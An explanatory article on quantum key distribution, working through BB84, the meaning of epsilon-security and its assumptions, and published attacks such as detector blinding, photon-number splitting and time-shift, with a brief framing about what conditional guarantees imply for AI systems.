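# Attacks on provably secure quantum cryptography and what they imply for guarantees about AI systems

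## What does a security proof for quantum key distribution promise, and on what conditions?

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties create a shared secret key by exchanging quantum signals, usually weak pulses of light. By convention, the sender is called Alice, the receiver Bob and the eavesdropper Eve. *Quantum cryptography* (Bennett and Brassard, 1984) introduced BB84, the first and most widely used protocol, and described a channel on which eavesdropping very probably leaves a detectable disturbance. Theorists later proved that BB84 keeps the key secret even from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. Companies now sell QKD equipment.

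Since 2000, researchers have nonetheless broken working QKD systems, including commercial ones, mostly by finding hardware that behaved differently from the devices described in the proofs. These attacks are also relevant to AI, where researchers now propose proofs and certificates of safe behaviour that hold only under stated assumptions.

### The problem of sharing a key

Alice and Bob can easily communicate in secret if they already share a long random key, but getting the key to both of them is hard. With such a key, they can use the one-time pad, in which Alice combines each bit of her message with one bit of the key and Bob reverses the operation. The encrypted text reveals nothing about the message's contents if the key is secret, never reused and as long as the message.

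Most systems today rely on mathematical problems that are believed to be hard. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large quantum computer could do it efficiently, so Eve can record encrypted traffic now and read it later if factoring becomes practical. *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution* (Ferradini, Sandfuchs and colleagues, 2025) points out that such schemes also lack an explicit bound on the probability of a break, which a QKD proof provides.

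A single photon can carry a bit in its polarisation, the direction in which its field oscillates. Alice can encode the bit in a "straight" basis, where horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1, or in a "diagonal" basis, where the two slanted directions mean 0 and 1. Measuring the photon in the basis she used returns her bit, but measuring it in the other basis returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and destroys the original state. Eve cannot copy the photon and wait for more information, because quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown state.

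### BB84 step by step

For each signal, Alice picks a random bit and a random basis, encodes the bit in a photon using that basis, and sends it to Bob. Bob measures each arriving photon in a random basis and records the result. Once he has measured them all, they announce their bases, but not their bits, over a public channel and discard every round in which the bases differ. This step is called sifting. Six rounds might go as follows.

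| Round | Alice's bit | Alice's basis | Bob's basis | Bob's result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | straight | straight | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | diagonal | straight | random | no |
| 3 | 1 | straight | straight | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | straight | diagonal | random | no |
| 5 | 1 | diagonal | diagonal | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 0 | diagonal | straight | random | no |

On a perfect line with no eavesdropper, the two sifted strings (here 0, 1, 1) would be identical. To find out how far they differ in practice, Alice and Bob announce a random sample of the sifted bits and count the disagreements. The share of compared bits that disagree is the quantum bit error rate, or QBER. If it exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, they abort. Otherwise, they discard the announced bits and continue with the rest. In the version analysed in *Simple Proof of Security of the BB84 Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*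 (Shor and Preskill, 2000), Alice sends slightly more than 4n signals. About 2n survive sifting, of which n are used for the test and n become raw key. When Eve handles the signals, she does not know which ones will be tested, so she cannot disturb those less, and the sample's error rate is a fair estimate of the rate in the remaining bits.

Alice's and Bob's remaining strings still differ in places. In error correction, Alice publicly sends check information, such as whether a given group of her bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and Bob uses it to repair his string. They then compare a short tag computed from each string to confirm that the strings match. Eve hears all of this, so Alice and Bob must count every disclosed bit as a bit she has learned.

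The last step is privacy amplification. Suppose Eve knows one bit of a pair, but Alice and Bob do not know which. If they replace the pair with a single bit that records whether the two are equal, Eve knows nothing about the new bit. Similarly, a randomly chosen hash function compresses a long, partly secret string into a shorter one that is almost entirely secret.

### What a simple attack costs Eve

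Suppose Eve intercepts every photon, measures it in a random basis and sends Bob a new photon that matches her result. In half of the rounds that survive sifting, she chooses Alice's basis, reads the bit correctly and causes no error. In the other half, she measures and resends in the wrong basis, so Bob, who measures in Alice's basis, gets a random bit that is wrong half the time. The error rate in the sifted key is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 25%. On an otherwise perfect line, a test of 100 bits would miss this attack with probability (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion.

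If Eve intercepts only one photon in five, however, the error rate is just 5%, which could pass for ordinary noise, and once the bases are public she knows 10% of the sifted bits for certain. Because Alice and Bob cannot tell noise from eavesdropping, the security proofs all make the cautious assumption that Eve caused every error. They then bound how much she could have learned while causing no more errors than Alice and Bob observed. That bound has to cover much cleverer attacks, including ones in which she stores quantum systems and measures them all together after hearing the public discussion.

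### How much key an error rate leaves

The answer uses the binary entropy, h(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q). If each position is wrong with probability Q, describing which positions are wrong takes an average of h(Q) bits per position. h(Q) is 0 when there are no errors and 1 when Q is one half.

Portmann and Renner (2021), in *Security in quantum cryptography*, derive the key rate as a subtraction. For a long sifted string of n bits with error rate Q, Eve's uncertainty about Alice's string is at least n(1 − h(Q)). Error correction at the theoretical limit then discloses another n·h(Q) bits. What remains for the key is n(1 − 2h(Q)), so the ideal rate per sifted bit is

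r = 1 − 2h(Q).

At an error rate of 1%, this leaves 84% of the sifted bits. At 5% it leaves 43%, at 10% only 6%, and near 11% none. An intercept-and-resend attack on every photon causes an error rate of 25%, which is above this limit, so the protocol aborts. The 11% limit applies to BB84 with this kind of processing; some variants, such as a protocol with three bases, tolerate more noise.

Alice and Bob never see Eve's data, so the proof needs another way to bound what she knows about the key. One way is to use an uncertainty relation. Suppose Alice could have measured her signals in either of two complementary bases. The better Bob could predict her results in one basis, the less anyone else can know about her results in the other. A low error rate in the test shows that Bob would have predicted well, which limits Eve's knowledge of the key. Deng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *FVQKD*, verified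 a BB84 proof of this kind in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Their version uses one basis for the key and the other for the test.

Their theorem also covers runs of finite length, which real systems need, because the simple rate above is exact only for infinitely long strings. With n key bits, k test bits and a tolerated error rate Q, the final key is secure if its length ℓ satisfies

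ℓ ≤ n[q − h(Q + μ)] − leak − log₂(2 / (s²c)).

Here q describes how well Alice's two bases are separated, with q = 1 in the ideal case. The margin μ allows for the chance that the test sample had a lower error rate than the rest, and "leak" is the number of bits disclosed in error correction. The failure probabilities that the users will accept are s for secrecy and c for matching keys.

Suppose Alice and Bob have 100,000 key bits, 100,000 test bits, a 2% error rate, ideal error correction and s = c = 10⁻¹⁰. The margin μ is then about 2.2 percentage points, so they must act as if the error rate were 4.2%. They can extract about 60,700 secret bits, against 71,700 by the infinite-length formula. Within the mathematical model, making s another ten billion times smaller would shorten the key by only about 3,900 bits.

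### What epsilon means

No finite protocol delivers a perfect key. Eve might guess every basis correctly by luck, cause no errors and learn everything. The definition of security therefore requires the real key to differ from an ideal one by at most ε (epsilon).

The measure of difference is the trace distance, a number D between 0 and 1 for any two quantum states. If someone receives one of the two states at random, no physical experiment can identify which it is with a probability above ½ + D/2. Let ρ be the joint state of the real key and everything Eve holds, τ a perfectly uniform key, σ Eve's state taken alone, and p the probability that the protocol aborts. The key is ε-secret if, for every possible attack,

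(1 − p) × D(ρ, τ ⊗ σ) ≤ ε.

The symbol ⊗ joins two systems that have nothing to do with each other, so the ideal case is a random key about which Eve's data contain no information at all. A separate condition, correctness, limits the probability that Alice and Bob accept keys that differ. The two limits add up to the overall ε. (This definition replaced an earlier one under which, as Portmann and Renner (2014), in *Cryptographic security of quantum key distribution*, explain, the rest of a key could become insecure once part of it was revealed.)

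In practice, ε is the maximum probability that something goes wrong with the key. Ferradini and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁰ as a typical value and compare it with the accepted probability that a bridge will collapse. If a bank uses a QKD key in place of a perfect one, the chance of any particular bad event, such as a break-in to an account, rises by at most ε. These probabilities add up, so the total failure probability over n runs is at most nε. A system that produced a key every second for ten years would run about 315 million times. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, its total bound would be about 3%, so its designers would want a smaller ε.

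The parameter ε does not measure how bad a failure would be. A protocol that very rarely leaks one bit and a protocol that equally rarely leaks the entire key can have the same ε. A small ε means that the protocol is unlikely to both accept a key and fail. It does not mean that an accepted key is safe with probability 1 − ε. Under an attack that almost always triggers an abort, Eve may fully know the rare key that is accepted. The definition covers only secrecy and matching keys, not whether Alice and Bob get a key. Eve can always stop them from getting one by cutting the fibre, and a device that aborted every time would satisfy the definition perfectly. Users therefore also ask how often the protocol succeeds when nobody interferes.

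Engineers can measure that success rate, but not secrecy, because Alice and Bob cannot check what Eve knows. Experiments can show that a system is insecure but cannot rule out every possible attack, so the case for secrecy has to rest on a proof and its assumptions.

### The conditions

The literature sometimes describes QKD as "unconditionally secure", which means that the proof sets no limit on Eve's computing power. Portmann and Renner caution that other assumptions are still necessary. The following list combines the assumptions in Ferradini and colleagues with the more detailed conditions in Deng and colleagues.

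| Assumption | What has to be true | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum theory | The theory describes the devices and all of Eve's possible actions correctly and completely | An attack outside the theory would be outside the proof |
| Source | Alice's device emits the states that the protocol prescribes | Any additional state could carry her bit or basis to Eve |
| Detectors | Bob's device makes the prescribed measurement, and its chance of registering a signal does not depend on the basis | Otherwise the test bits may not represent the key bits |
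| Sealed laboratories | Nothing leaves except the intended signals and messages, and Eve has no way in | The proof treats all other data as hidden from her |
| True randomness | Eve cannot predict the random choices of bits and bases | If she knew each basis in advance, she could read the bits without causing errors |
| Authenticated channel | Eve can read the public messages but cannot forge or alter them | Otherwise she could pose as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob |

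Alice's and Bob's ordinary computers must also carry out their part of the protocol as written.

Some of these conditions are easier to meet than others. Quantum theory is among the best-tested theories in physics. Some authentication methods have their own security proofs, but they require Alice and Bob to share a short secret beforehand, so in practice QKD turns a short shared key into a long one. The randomness can be slightly imperfect, because designers can add a small known deviation to ε.

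The source and the detectors are more troublesome. Shor and Preskill wrote that their proof required perfect single-photon sources, but that most experimental systems used weak laser pulses, which no proof they knew of covered. Theorists later extended the proofs to such lasers with decoy states, a method in which Alice randomly varies the intensity of her pulses. In *Finite-key security analysis of the decoy-state BB84 QKD with passive measurement*, Mizutani, Kawakami and Kato (2025) call the resulting protocol the de facto standard for practical systems.

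A more general difficulty is that somebody has to translate lasers, fibres and electronics into the mathematical objects of the proof. Even the choice of what to count as one quantum system is open, since photons also differ in frequency, timing and number. *Cybersecurity of Quantum Key Distribution Implementations* (Alfassi, Gelles and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The theory of BB84 is about qubits, which are systems with two levels, but light has many more possible states, and Bob's detectors respond to some of them. If the description leaves out something physically present, the theorem remains true but does not apply to the machine. *Security proofs for practical QKD* (Tupkary, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats building a model and verifying that it fits the real system as a separate task that has to come before the proof.

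### Reading a guarantee in three parts

In *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?* (2018), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein divides a proper security theorem into three parts. The theorem assumes L, a statement of the laws of physics, and P, a description of the physical actions that Alice and Bob carry out, and it concludes S, a security property. An auditor can then check separately whether L is how the world works, whether P matches the product on sale, whether S covers what the users want, and whether the proof of S from L and P is correct.

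For BB84, L is quantum theory and S is ε-security. Everything else in the table belongs to P. Bernstein also argues that no physical device could satisfy P exactly, though other researchers dispute this. His division into three parts is useful whether or not he is right, and it applies to any guarantee that rests on a model of the world.

The number ε is a probability calculated assuming that L and P are true, so it does not include the chance that they are false. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that a product's detectors do not behave as P requires. That buyer's overall bound on the risk is about one in a hundred, and an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ adds almost nothing to it.

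Computer checking can settle the auditor's question about the proof, and it makes the conditions explicit, but it cannot establish that a given device meets them. The theorem of Deng and colleagues requires a description of the source and the measurements as input. The first assumption they list is that Alice's and Bob's devices have no side channels, meaning routes for leakage or interference that the model omits. One of their two examples is detector blinding, in which Eve uses bright light to take control of Bob's receiver.

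## How did bright light defeat receivers whose protocol had been proved secure?

In detector blinding, Eve shines strong light into Bob's receiver, which changes how its detectors work so that they stop responding to single photons. She then uses bright pulses to control which bits he records.

### From photon detector to light meter

Most QKD receivers detect photons with an avalanche photodiode, a semiconductor device under a high voltage. When that voltage is above a level called the breakdown voltage, one absorbed photon can free a charge that frees more charges in turn. If the current from this avalanche exceeds a fixed level, the electronics register a "click". The voltage then drops below breakdown, which stops the avalanche, and rises again so that the detector can respond to the next photon. Engineers call this way of operating Geiger mode.

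Below the breakdown voltage, the photodiode is in linear mode, where its current is proportional to the brightness of the light. A single photon has no noticeable effect, but the electronics still register a click whenever the current exceeds the fixed level. That level now corresponds to a particular brightness, so anyone who controls the light can decide when the detector clicks.

*Controlling passively-quenched single photon detectors by bright light* (Makarov, 2007) was an early report of such control. Makarov shone increasingly bright light on three models of this simple type of detector. The count rate rose, levelled off and then fell to exactly zero. After an avalanche, such a detector needs time to recharge, and under steady bright light new avalanches begin too early and stay too small to register. Makarov noted that nobody used detectors in this range of brightness. He thought that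 the commercial QKD systems of the time did not have this flaw, because they used gated detectors, which exceed their breakdown voltage only briefly, when a photon is due.

*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues, 2010) reported a similar flaw in gated detectors. Steady bright light drives a current through the photodiode and a resistor in its voltage supply. The resistor takes up part of the voltage, leaving too little for Geiger mode even when a photon is due. Strong light also heats the photodiode, which raises its breakdown voltage and likewise keeps it out of Geiger mode.

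### Why the error rate does not rise

Blinding alone would only stop Bob from receiving a key. To learn the key, Eve combines it with the intercept-and-resend attack, which on its own causes an error rate of 25%. She measures each of Alice's photons with a copy of Bob's receiver, then encodes her result in a bright pulse instead of a new photon and sends it to Bob.

Bob's receiver directs light to one of two detectors, one for 0 and one for 1. Eve's whole pulse reaches a single detector if Bob has chosen the same basis as she has, and half of it reaches each detector if he has chosen the other basis. Eve therefore needs a pulse that triggers a detector at full strength and never triggers one at half strength. According to Lydersen and colleagues, this requires the power at which every detector always clicks to be less than twice the power at which none ever does. When this condition holds,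 Bob registers Eve's bit if their bases match and nothing if they differ.

The table compares the two attacks on an otherwise perfect line.

| Bases | Single photons resent | Bright pulses to blinded detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Eve and Bob all use the same one | Bob gets the correct bit | Bob gets the correct bit |
| Alice and Bob use the same one, Eve the other | Bob gets a random bit, wrong half the time | No click, so the round counts as lost |
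| Alice and Bob use different ones | Discarded in sifting | Lost or discarded in sifting |

The rounds that would have exposed Eve are now recorded as losses. In every round that survives sifting, all three people used the same basis, so Eve read the bit and passed it on correctly. Alice and Bob test their bits and find no additional errors.

Eve's pulses produce no click about half the time, but she can easily hide this. Optical fibre normally absorbs most photons, and Bob's detectors usually miss more than half of those that arrive, whereas a pulse that is bright enough when it reaches a detector always registers. Liss and Mor (2020) point out in *From Practice to Theory* that Alice and Bob calculate losses separately from errors and may accept a loss rate above 99%.

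Decoy states, the method that extended the proofs to ordinary lasers, do not help against this attack. They detect an eavesdropper who treats pulses differently according to how many photons they contain. As Makarov explained, Eve does not count photons in this attack. She uses a faithful copy of Bob's receiver to measure whatever arrives, then forces his receiver to register her results.

### Two commercial systems

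Lydersen and colleagues tested Clavis2, made by the Swiss company ID Quantique, and QPN 5505, made by the American company MagiQ Technologies. They blinded both detectors in each system with steady light, which also eliminated the detectors' usual false counts. Then they added short pulses and recorded which pulses always caused a click and which never did.

The attack requires the power that reliably triggers the less sensitive detector to be less than twice the highest power to which neither detector ever responds. The ratio was about 1.4 in Clavis2 and about 1.6 over much of the range tested in QPN 5505, so perfect eavesdropping was possible in principle on both systems.

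The researchers measured how the detectors in both products responded and gave a detailed diagram of a proposed eavesdropping device made from off-the-shelf parts, but they did not steal a key from either product. They thought building the device for a commercial system would not expose the problem any further and that the effort was better spent on closing the loophole. The paper's claim that both systems "can be fully cracked" therefore rests on measurements of the detectors and on argument about everything else, such as timing, alignment and software behaviour.

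### A complete eavesdropper

Gerhardt, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Full-field implementation of a perfect eavesdropper on a quantum cryptography system*, built a complete eavesdropper, Eve, and inserted it into a research system in Singapore. The system's 290-metre fibre link ran through four buildings of a university campus. It used a protocol related to BB84. A source produces pairs of entangled photons, and Alice and Bob each measure one photon from every pair. Earlier experiments had used the same system, and the team kept its existing settings.

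In a five-minute trial, Eve detected about 8.7 million signals and sent Bob a bright pulse for each. Of these, 99.75% caused a click, and none caused a click in the wrong detector. Two detectors clicked together only four times. The team then ran key-exchange sessions with and without Eve. The key rates were about the same, and the error rate stayed at the equipment's normal 5–6%.

Eve's computer derived her sifted key using only her own detection records and the messages that Alice and Bob exchanged publicly. Her key was identical to Bob's in all four eavesdropped sessions. In one session, Alice and Bob compressed 393,323 sifted bits into a "secret" key of 218,462 bits to account for error correction and for what an eavesdropper might know. This gave no protection, because Eve already knew Bob's entire sifted key and could compress it in the same way.

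The experiment also showed that getting from a controllable detector to a stolen key takes a lot of work. One of Bob's four detectors had a much higher threshold than the others, so the half-pulse condition initially failed, and the team had to refine Eve's control signals. Eve also delayed the signals by about 200 nanoseconds, which Alice and Bob did not notice because they synchronised their clocks using the arriving photons.

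Gerhardt and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper can take the whole key over an installed link while every quantity that Alice and Bob monitor looks normal. They attacked a research system whose detectors were of a different type from those in Clavis2 and QPN 5505, so their result does not prove that the proposed device would have worked on either product. They extracted Eve's key from recorded data after the sessions, but a real eavesdropper could do the same.

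### The assumption that failed

Theorists already knew that Eve might send Bob more than one photon. Standard detectors cannot count photons, so proofs usually describe them as threshold detectors, which click if at least one photon arrives. *Universal Squash Model For Optical Communications Using Linear Optics And Threshold Detectors* (2010), for example, explicitly assumes such detectors. Under that assumption, a bright pulse in the wrong basis would reach both of Bob's detectors and make both click.

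Security proofs can handle these double clicks. *Squashing Models for Optical Measurements in Quantum Communication* (Beaudry, Moroder and Lütkenhaus, 2008) examines when a receiver that accepts many photons can be analysed as if it measured only one. For BB84 this works if Bob records a random bit for each double click, a rule also described in *Assumptions in Quantum Cryptography* (2015). Half of those random bits are wrong, so with true threshold detectors Eve's bright pulses would cause the same 25% error rate as resending single photons, and Alice and Bob would abort.

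The proofs thus allowed for bright pulses, but only if they fell on detectors that always respond to light. The assumption that failed was that each detector clicks, with a fixed efficiency, when at least one photon reaches it, whatever other light Eve sends. A blinded detector receives enormous numbers of photons without clicking. As a result, Bob's chance of registering a signal depended on whether his basis matched Eve's, which the proofs also rule out. (The Singapore system broke the double-click rule too, because it discarded such events, but Eve caused so few of them that this made no difference.)

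In Bernstein's terms, the laws of physics L held and the proof was valid, but the description P did not match the receiver. A more accurate description would have given the right answer. Lydersen, Makarov and Skaar (2011), in *Comment on "Resilience of gated avalanche photodiodes against bright illumination attacks in quantum cryptography"*, note that some proofs include detectors that respond in this way. Those proofs give a secret key rate of zero for such receivers.

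Stipčević (2014), in *Preventing detector blinding attack and other strong light attacks*, argues instead that blinding is an attack on the receiver's source of random numbers. This fits receivers like the one in Singapore, where a half-silvered mirror sends each photon at random towards one basis or the other, but a bright pulse divides at the mirror, so Eve in effect chooses the basis. In Clavis2 and QPN 5505, however, Bob's equipment selected the basis for each signal. His choices remained random, and Eve controlled only which of them led to a click. The detectors' response to bright light is therefore the more general explanation.

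### Were the detectors set up wrongly?

Yuan, Dynes and Shields, researchers at Toshiba, which was developing its own QKD systems, argued that the fault lay in how the detectors had been operated. In *Avoiding the Detector Blinding Attack on Quantum Cryptography* (2010), they said that the attack succeeds only if the circuit contains an unnecessary resistor or the level of current that counts as a click is too high. They explained that the regular voltage pulses in a gated detector make the current rise and fall even under bright light. If the click level is low enough, these fluctuations register as clicks, so the detector clicks constantly instead of going silent and Eve cannot control it.

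Their measurements supported this. With a large resistor, their detector went blind over a range of brightness, but the blind range disappeared when they removed the resistor and set the click level properly. In a longer paper, *Resilience of gated avalanche photodiodes against bright illumination attacks in quantum cryptography* (2011), Yuan, Dynes and Shields wrote that researchers should distinguish "incorrect operation" from "genuine loopholes", and that the click level in Clavis2 was more than twice as high as necessary. They also proposed monitoring the photodiode's current as a second safeguard, because bright light produces far more current than single photons do.

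Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Reply to "Avoiding the Detector Blinding Attack on Quantum Cryptography"*, agreed that the suggested changes would make blinding harder. But they had used Clavis2 with its factory settings, as a customer would. QPN 5505 had arrived without factory settings, so they followed the manual and chose the settings that gave the best performance. They had also removed the resistor from Clavis2 and still blinded it. A gated detector is already in linear mode between gates, so Eve can send a pulse just after a gate without first blinding the detector. By then, the group had managed to control all six avalanche-photodiode detectors it had examined thoroughly.

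Neither group had tested exactly what the other claimed. Lydersen and colleagues blinded Clavis2 with its resistor removed but its click level still at the factory setting. They expected that another form of blinding would defeat a detector with the resistor removed and the click level adjusted, but they had not shown it. The Toshiba group had tested both changes together, mainly against steady light, and relied on current monitoring to catch light that varied over time.

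The argument then moved to the monitor. Lydersen, Makarov and Skaar asked how high a current must be to count as abnormal, and said that a security proof would have to supply the limit. They also pointed to an attack with pulses of fewer than 120 photons, which they expected such a monitor to miss. Yuan, Dynes and Shields (2011), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Resilience of gated avalanche photodiodes'"*, tested this and measured a current more than 40 times the normal one. The attack's published error rate was also above 12%, which Alice and Bob would notice. The Toshiba researchers made the stronger case on this example, but they still had no proof that keeping the current below a given limit would also limit Eve's knowledge.

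Other tests made it harder to blame every failure on settings. *Controlling an actively-quenched single photon detector with bright light* (Sauge, Lydersen and colleagues, 2008) reports three ways to blind a widely used commercial detector that was not gated. One overheated the detector, and the other two exploited previously unknown faults in its voltage supply. Advice about resistors and click levels in gated detectors would not have prevented these attacks.

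Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Strong pulse illumination hacks self-differencing avalanche photodiode detectors*, tested a high-speed gated detector under a published set of "best-practice criteria". The criteria dealt with steady light, but the team blinded the detector with rapid pulses. This evidence is not conclusive either. To allow for noise, the detector's supplier had set the click level about four times higher than was needed to separate real signals from background, so the Toshiba group's original objection may still apply. Gao and colleagues also processed the detector's signal in software, and they argued but did not demonstrate that their pulses could go undetected by a current monitor.

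The Toshiba researchers showed that careful design can stop some forms of blinding. This matters to engineers, but it does not restore the guarantee, because the proofs require the detector to behave correctly under any light Eve can send, and the experiments covered only certain kinds. A buyer's security also depends on the shipped settings, and those in Clavis2 left the detectors open to control by an attacker.

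### Could Bob simply measure the light?

An obvious remedy is to put a power meter at the entrance to Bob's receiver. In the 2010 Route Fifty news report *Quantum crypto products cracked by researchers*, Xiao Tang, who led quantum communications work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggested adding devices of this kind. He also doubted that the attack could leave no trace, because he expected Eve's interception to increase Bob's error rate. Interception does increase it when Eve resends photons, but not when she blinds the detectors, and the error rate in Singapore did not rise.

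His point about the light is stronger. Lydersen and colleagues had themselves written that a power meter seemed an adequate way to prevent blinding, though with two reservations. The meter's reading would have to become part of the security proof, and near the transition between linear and Geiger mode, very faint pulses might be enough to control a detector. The Toshiba group preferred to monitor the current because a separate meter needs some of the incoming light, which reduces the key rate and the range. Gerhardt and colleagues mentioned another option, using a calibrated light source inside Bob's device to check at random times that the detectors still respond to single photons. They noted that nobody had yet built a countermeasure that fitted into the existing proofs.

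### Disclosure and maturity

Lydersen and colleagues informed both companies before publishing. ID Quantique had already introduced countermeasures. MagiQ said it had discontinued the QPN 5505, and the researchers had no access to its newer models.

The researchers described quantum hacking as a sign of the field's "mature state", not as a case against QKD. They compared it with the history of RSA, where years of public attacks on implementations had led to better ones. The comparison is reasonable as an account of how security engineering improves, but QKD's main advantage over RSA is its proof. Lydersen, Makarov and Skaar acknowledged in 2011 that intuitive countermeasures against known attacks could not make practical QKD provably secure. They said provable security would require engineers and theorists to change the devices or the proofs until the two matched.

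### Could routine testing have found the flaw?

The experiment came before the theory here, which is unusual in quantum information science. Liss and Mor argue that theorists could and should have predicted the attack. A proof requires knowing how Bob's detectors respond to any number of photons, and they write that nobody seems to have investigated this systematically before the attack. A careful test would have revealed two limits with a wide range between them, in which the detector still works but in linear mode. A tester might have expected only one limit, above which the detector visibly fails or burns out.

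Alfassi and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. In software security, fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour. Their "quantum fuzzing" does the same with light. The tester starts with the signals that the protocol allows and varies one property at a time, such as frequency, arrival time or brightness. When an input causes odd behaviour, the tester combines it with others. The tester has to know which signals are valid but doesn't need to know how the device works inside.

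Alfassi and colleagues then describe how this would have exposed blinding. A very bright pulse causes no click, which is surprising because more light should make a click more likely. The tester therefore sends a second pulse after the bright one. A weak second pulse causes no click, while a strong one always causes a click in the matching detector and never in the detectors for the other basis. From these three observations, they calculate a complete attack by starting with the results Eve wants Bob to record and working backwards to the light that would produce them.

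Makarov's early measurements make the first step plausible, because he too turned up the light and saw the counts fall to zero. The rest of the argument benefits from hindsight. Alfassi and colleagues recommend taking variations from well-known attacks, but one of the two works they cite for varying brightness is the 2010 paper by Lydersen and colleagues, which an earlier tester would not have had. The other, from 2004, describes an attack with many-photon pulses, so that tester would still have had some reason to try bright light. Alfassi and colleagues have not used the method to find an unknown flaw, and they leave building a physical fuzzing device to future work.

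Like any experiment, fuzzing cannot show that a receiver is safe, as they acknowledge. The blinding experiments show how easily a test could miss a weakness. The Toshiba group's detector went blind only within a certain range of brightness, which narrowed as the resistor became smaller. Sauge and colleagues blinded their detector with repeated pulses, and Gao and colleagues' method required pulses synchronised with the detector's gates. A tester who tried only steady light might have passed the last two detectors.

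## What else did the models leave out?

Detector blinding broke the assumption about how Bob's detectors respond to light. Other attacks have broken other assumptions about the equipment.

| What the proof assumed | What the equipment did | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each pulse contains one photon | Lasers sometimes emitted two or more | Photon-number splitting |
| Both detectors are equally sensitive at every moment | One opened slightly before the other | Time-shift |
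| Only the intended signals leave the laboratory | Internal parts reflected light, and electronics gave off radio waves | Reflected-light probing and radio eavesdropping |
| Components keep the properties that engineers measured | Strong laser light altered them | Laser damage |
| The time of a click does not depend on brightness | Brighter pulses caused earlier clicks | Energy-time |

### Pulses with more than one photon

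Most systems use weak laser pulses that contain less than one photon on average, but the number in each pulse varies at random. If the mean is μ, a pulse contains n photons with probability e^(−μ)μⁿ/n!. At μ = 0.1, about 90.5% of pulses are empty, 9.0% contain one photon and 0.47% contain two or more.

Brassard, Lütkenhaus and colleagues, in *Security Aspects of Practical Quantum Cryptography*, analysed photon-number splitting, an attack on the last group. Eve counts the photons in each pulse without disturbing their polarisation. If there are at least two, she stores one and sends the rest to Bob. Once Alice and Bob announce their bases, she measures her photon in the correct basis and learns the bit without causing any errors.

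Losses in the fibre make the attack much more effective. Suppose the fibre passes 1% of the light and Bob's detectors are perfect. An average of 0.001 photons per pulse reaches him, so he expects to detect about 0.10% of pulses. Eve replaces the fibre with a lossless one, blocks every single-photon pulse and forwards about one in five of the multi-photon pulses. Bob still detects 0.10% of pulses, but Eve knows every bit.

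Security therefore requires more detections than multi-photon pulses. If the fibre passes a fraction T of the light, Bob detects about μT of all pulses, while about μ²/2 of all pulses contain several photons, so the mean photon number μ must be below 2T, which is 0.02 in this example. Even below that limit, Alice and Bob must assume that Eve knows one detected bit for every multi-photon pulse. At most a fraction μT − μ²/2 of pulses can then contribute secret bits. This is largest when μ = T, and at T = 1% it is 0.005%, or one pulse in 20,000.

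Brassard and colleagues calculated a maximum secure distance of about 24 km using detector data from one real experiment, with a mean of only 0.0045 photons per pulse. At the usual mean of 0.1, no distance was secure. According to Alfassi and colleagues, the attack showed that every QKD experiment up to about 2000 was insecure.

Nobody could have used the full attack to steal those keys, because it needs a quantum memory, a way to count photons without destroying them and a lossless channel, none of which was available. But the proofs set no limit on Eve's technology, so the experiments lacked the guarantee they seemed to have.

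### How decoy states repaired the source

Hwang's *Quantum Key Distribution with High Loss* proposed adding decoy pulses to detect this attack. *Decoy State Quantum Key Distribution*, by Lo, Ma and Chen, then gave a rigorous security analysis. Eve can count the photons in a pulse, but Alice varies the intensity at random, so Eve cannot tell whether a two-photon pulse is a decoy or a signal and has to treat both the same way.

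Let Yₙ be the share of n-photon pulses that Bob detects. At mean intensity μ, the share of all pulses that he detects is

Q(μ) = e^(−μ) × (Y₀ + Y₁μ + Y₂μ²/2 + Y₃μ³/6 + …).

Alice and Bob measure Q at several intensities. Each measurement gives them another equation with the same unknown Ys, so they can work out how many single-photon pulses reached Bob. They bound the error rate of those pulses in a similar way.

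In the example above, suppose Alice adds decoys with a mean of 0.02 photons. Without Eve, Bob would detect about 0.02% of them. But only about 0.02% of the decoys contain two or more photons, and Eve forwards one in five of these, so Bob detects about 0.004%, and the shortfall reveals the attack.

Because Alice and Bob no longer have to assume the worst about every multi-photon pulse, Alice can send much brighter pulses. Lo and colleagues calculated that a mean of about 0.5 photons per pulse would be best for one existing experiment. With a fibre that passes 1% of the light, Bob would detect single-photon pulses in about 0.30% of all rounds, 60 times the 0.005% available without decoys. For that experiment, the secure distance rose from about 30 km to over 140 km.

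The repair used essentially the same hardware but changed the protocol and the proof together, so the proof now described lasers that engineers actually had. It also added the assumption that decoys and signals are identical in wavelength, timing and every other property except intensity.

### Detectors that open at different times

Proofs commonly assume that Bob is equally likely to detect a 0 and a 1. But two gated detectors rarely open at exactly the same moment, so a photon that arrives early may be much more likely to trigger the detector for 0, and one that arrives late to trigger the detector for 1.

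In *Time-shift attack in practical quantum cryptosystems*, Qi, Fung and colleagues proposed exploiting this difference. Eve sends each pulse through a shorter or a longer fibre, so it arrives early or late. If Bob announces a detection, she can guess his bit from the delay she chose. She never measures the photon, so she does not disturb its state.

Zhao, Fung and colleagues (2007), in *Quantum hacking*, tested the idea on a modified commercial system from ID Quantique. The system used a calibration program to set the timing of its two detectors. In 106 of 2,844 runs of the program, or about 4%, the mismatch between the detectors reached its largest value. The 4% is how often the system was most vulnerable, not the share of the key that Eve learned.

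In one such case, early pulses caused 10,992 clicks for 0 and 1,541 for 1, while late pulses caused 1,231 for 0 and 4,059 for 1. If Eve sends 23% of the pulses early and the rest late, Bob gets almost equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so he sees nothing odd. A standard analysis that ignored the attack gave Alice and Bob 1,297 secret bits. An analysis that included Eve's knowledge showed that at most 1,131 could be secret, so at least 166 bits, or 13%, were not.

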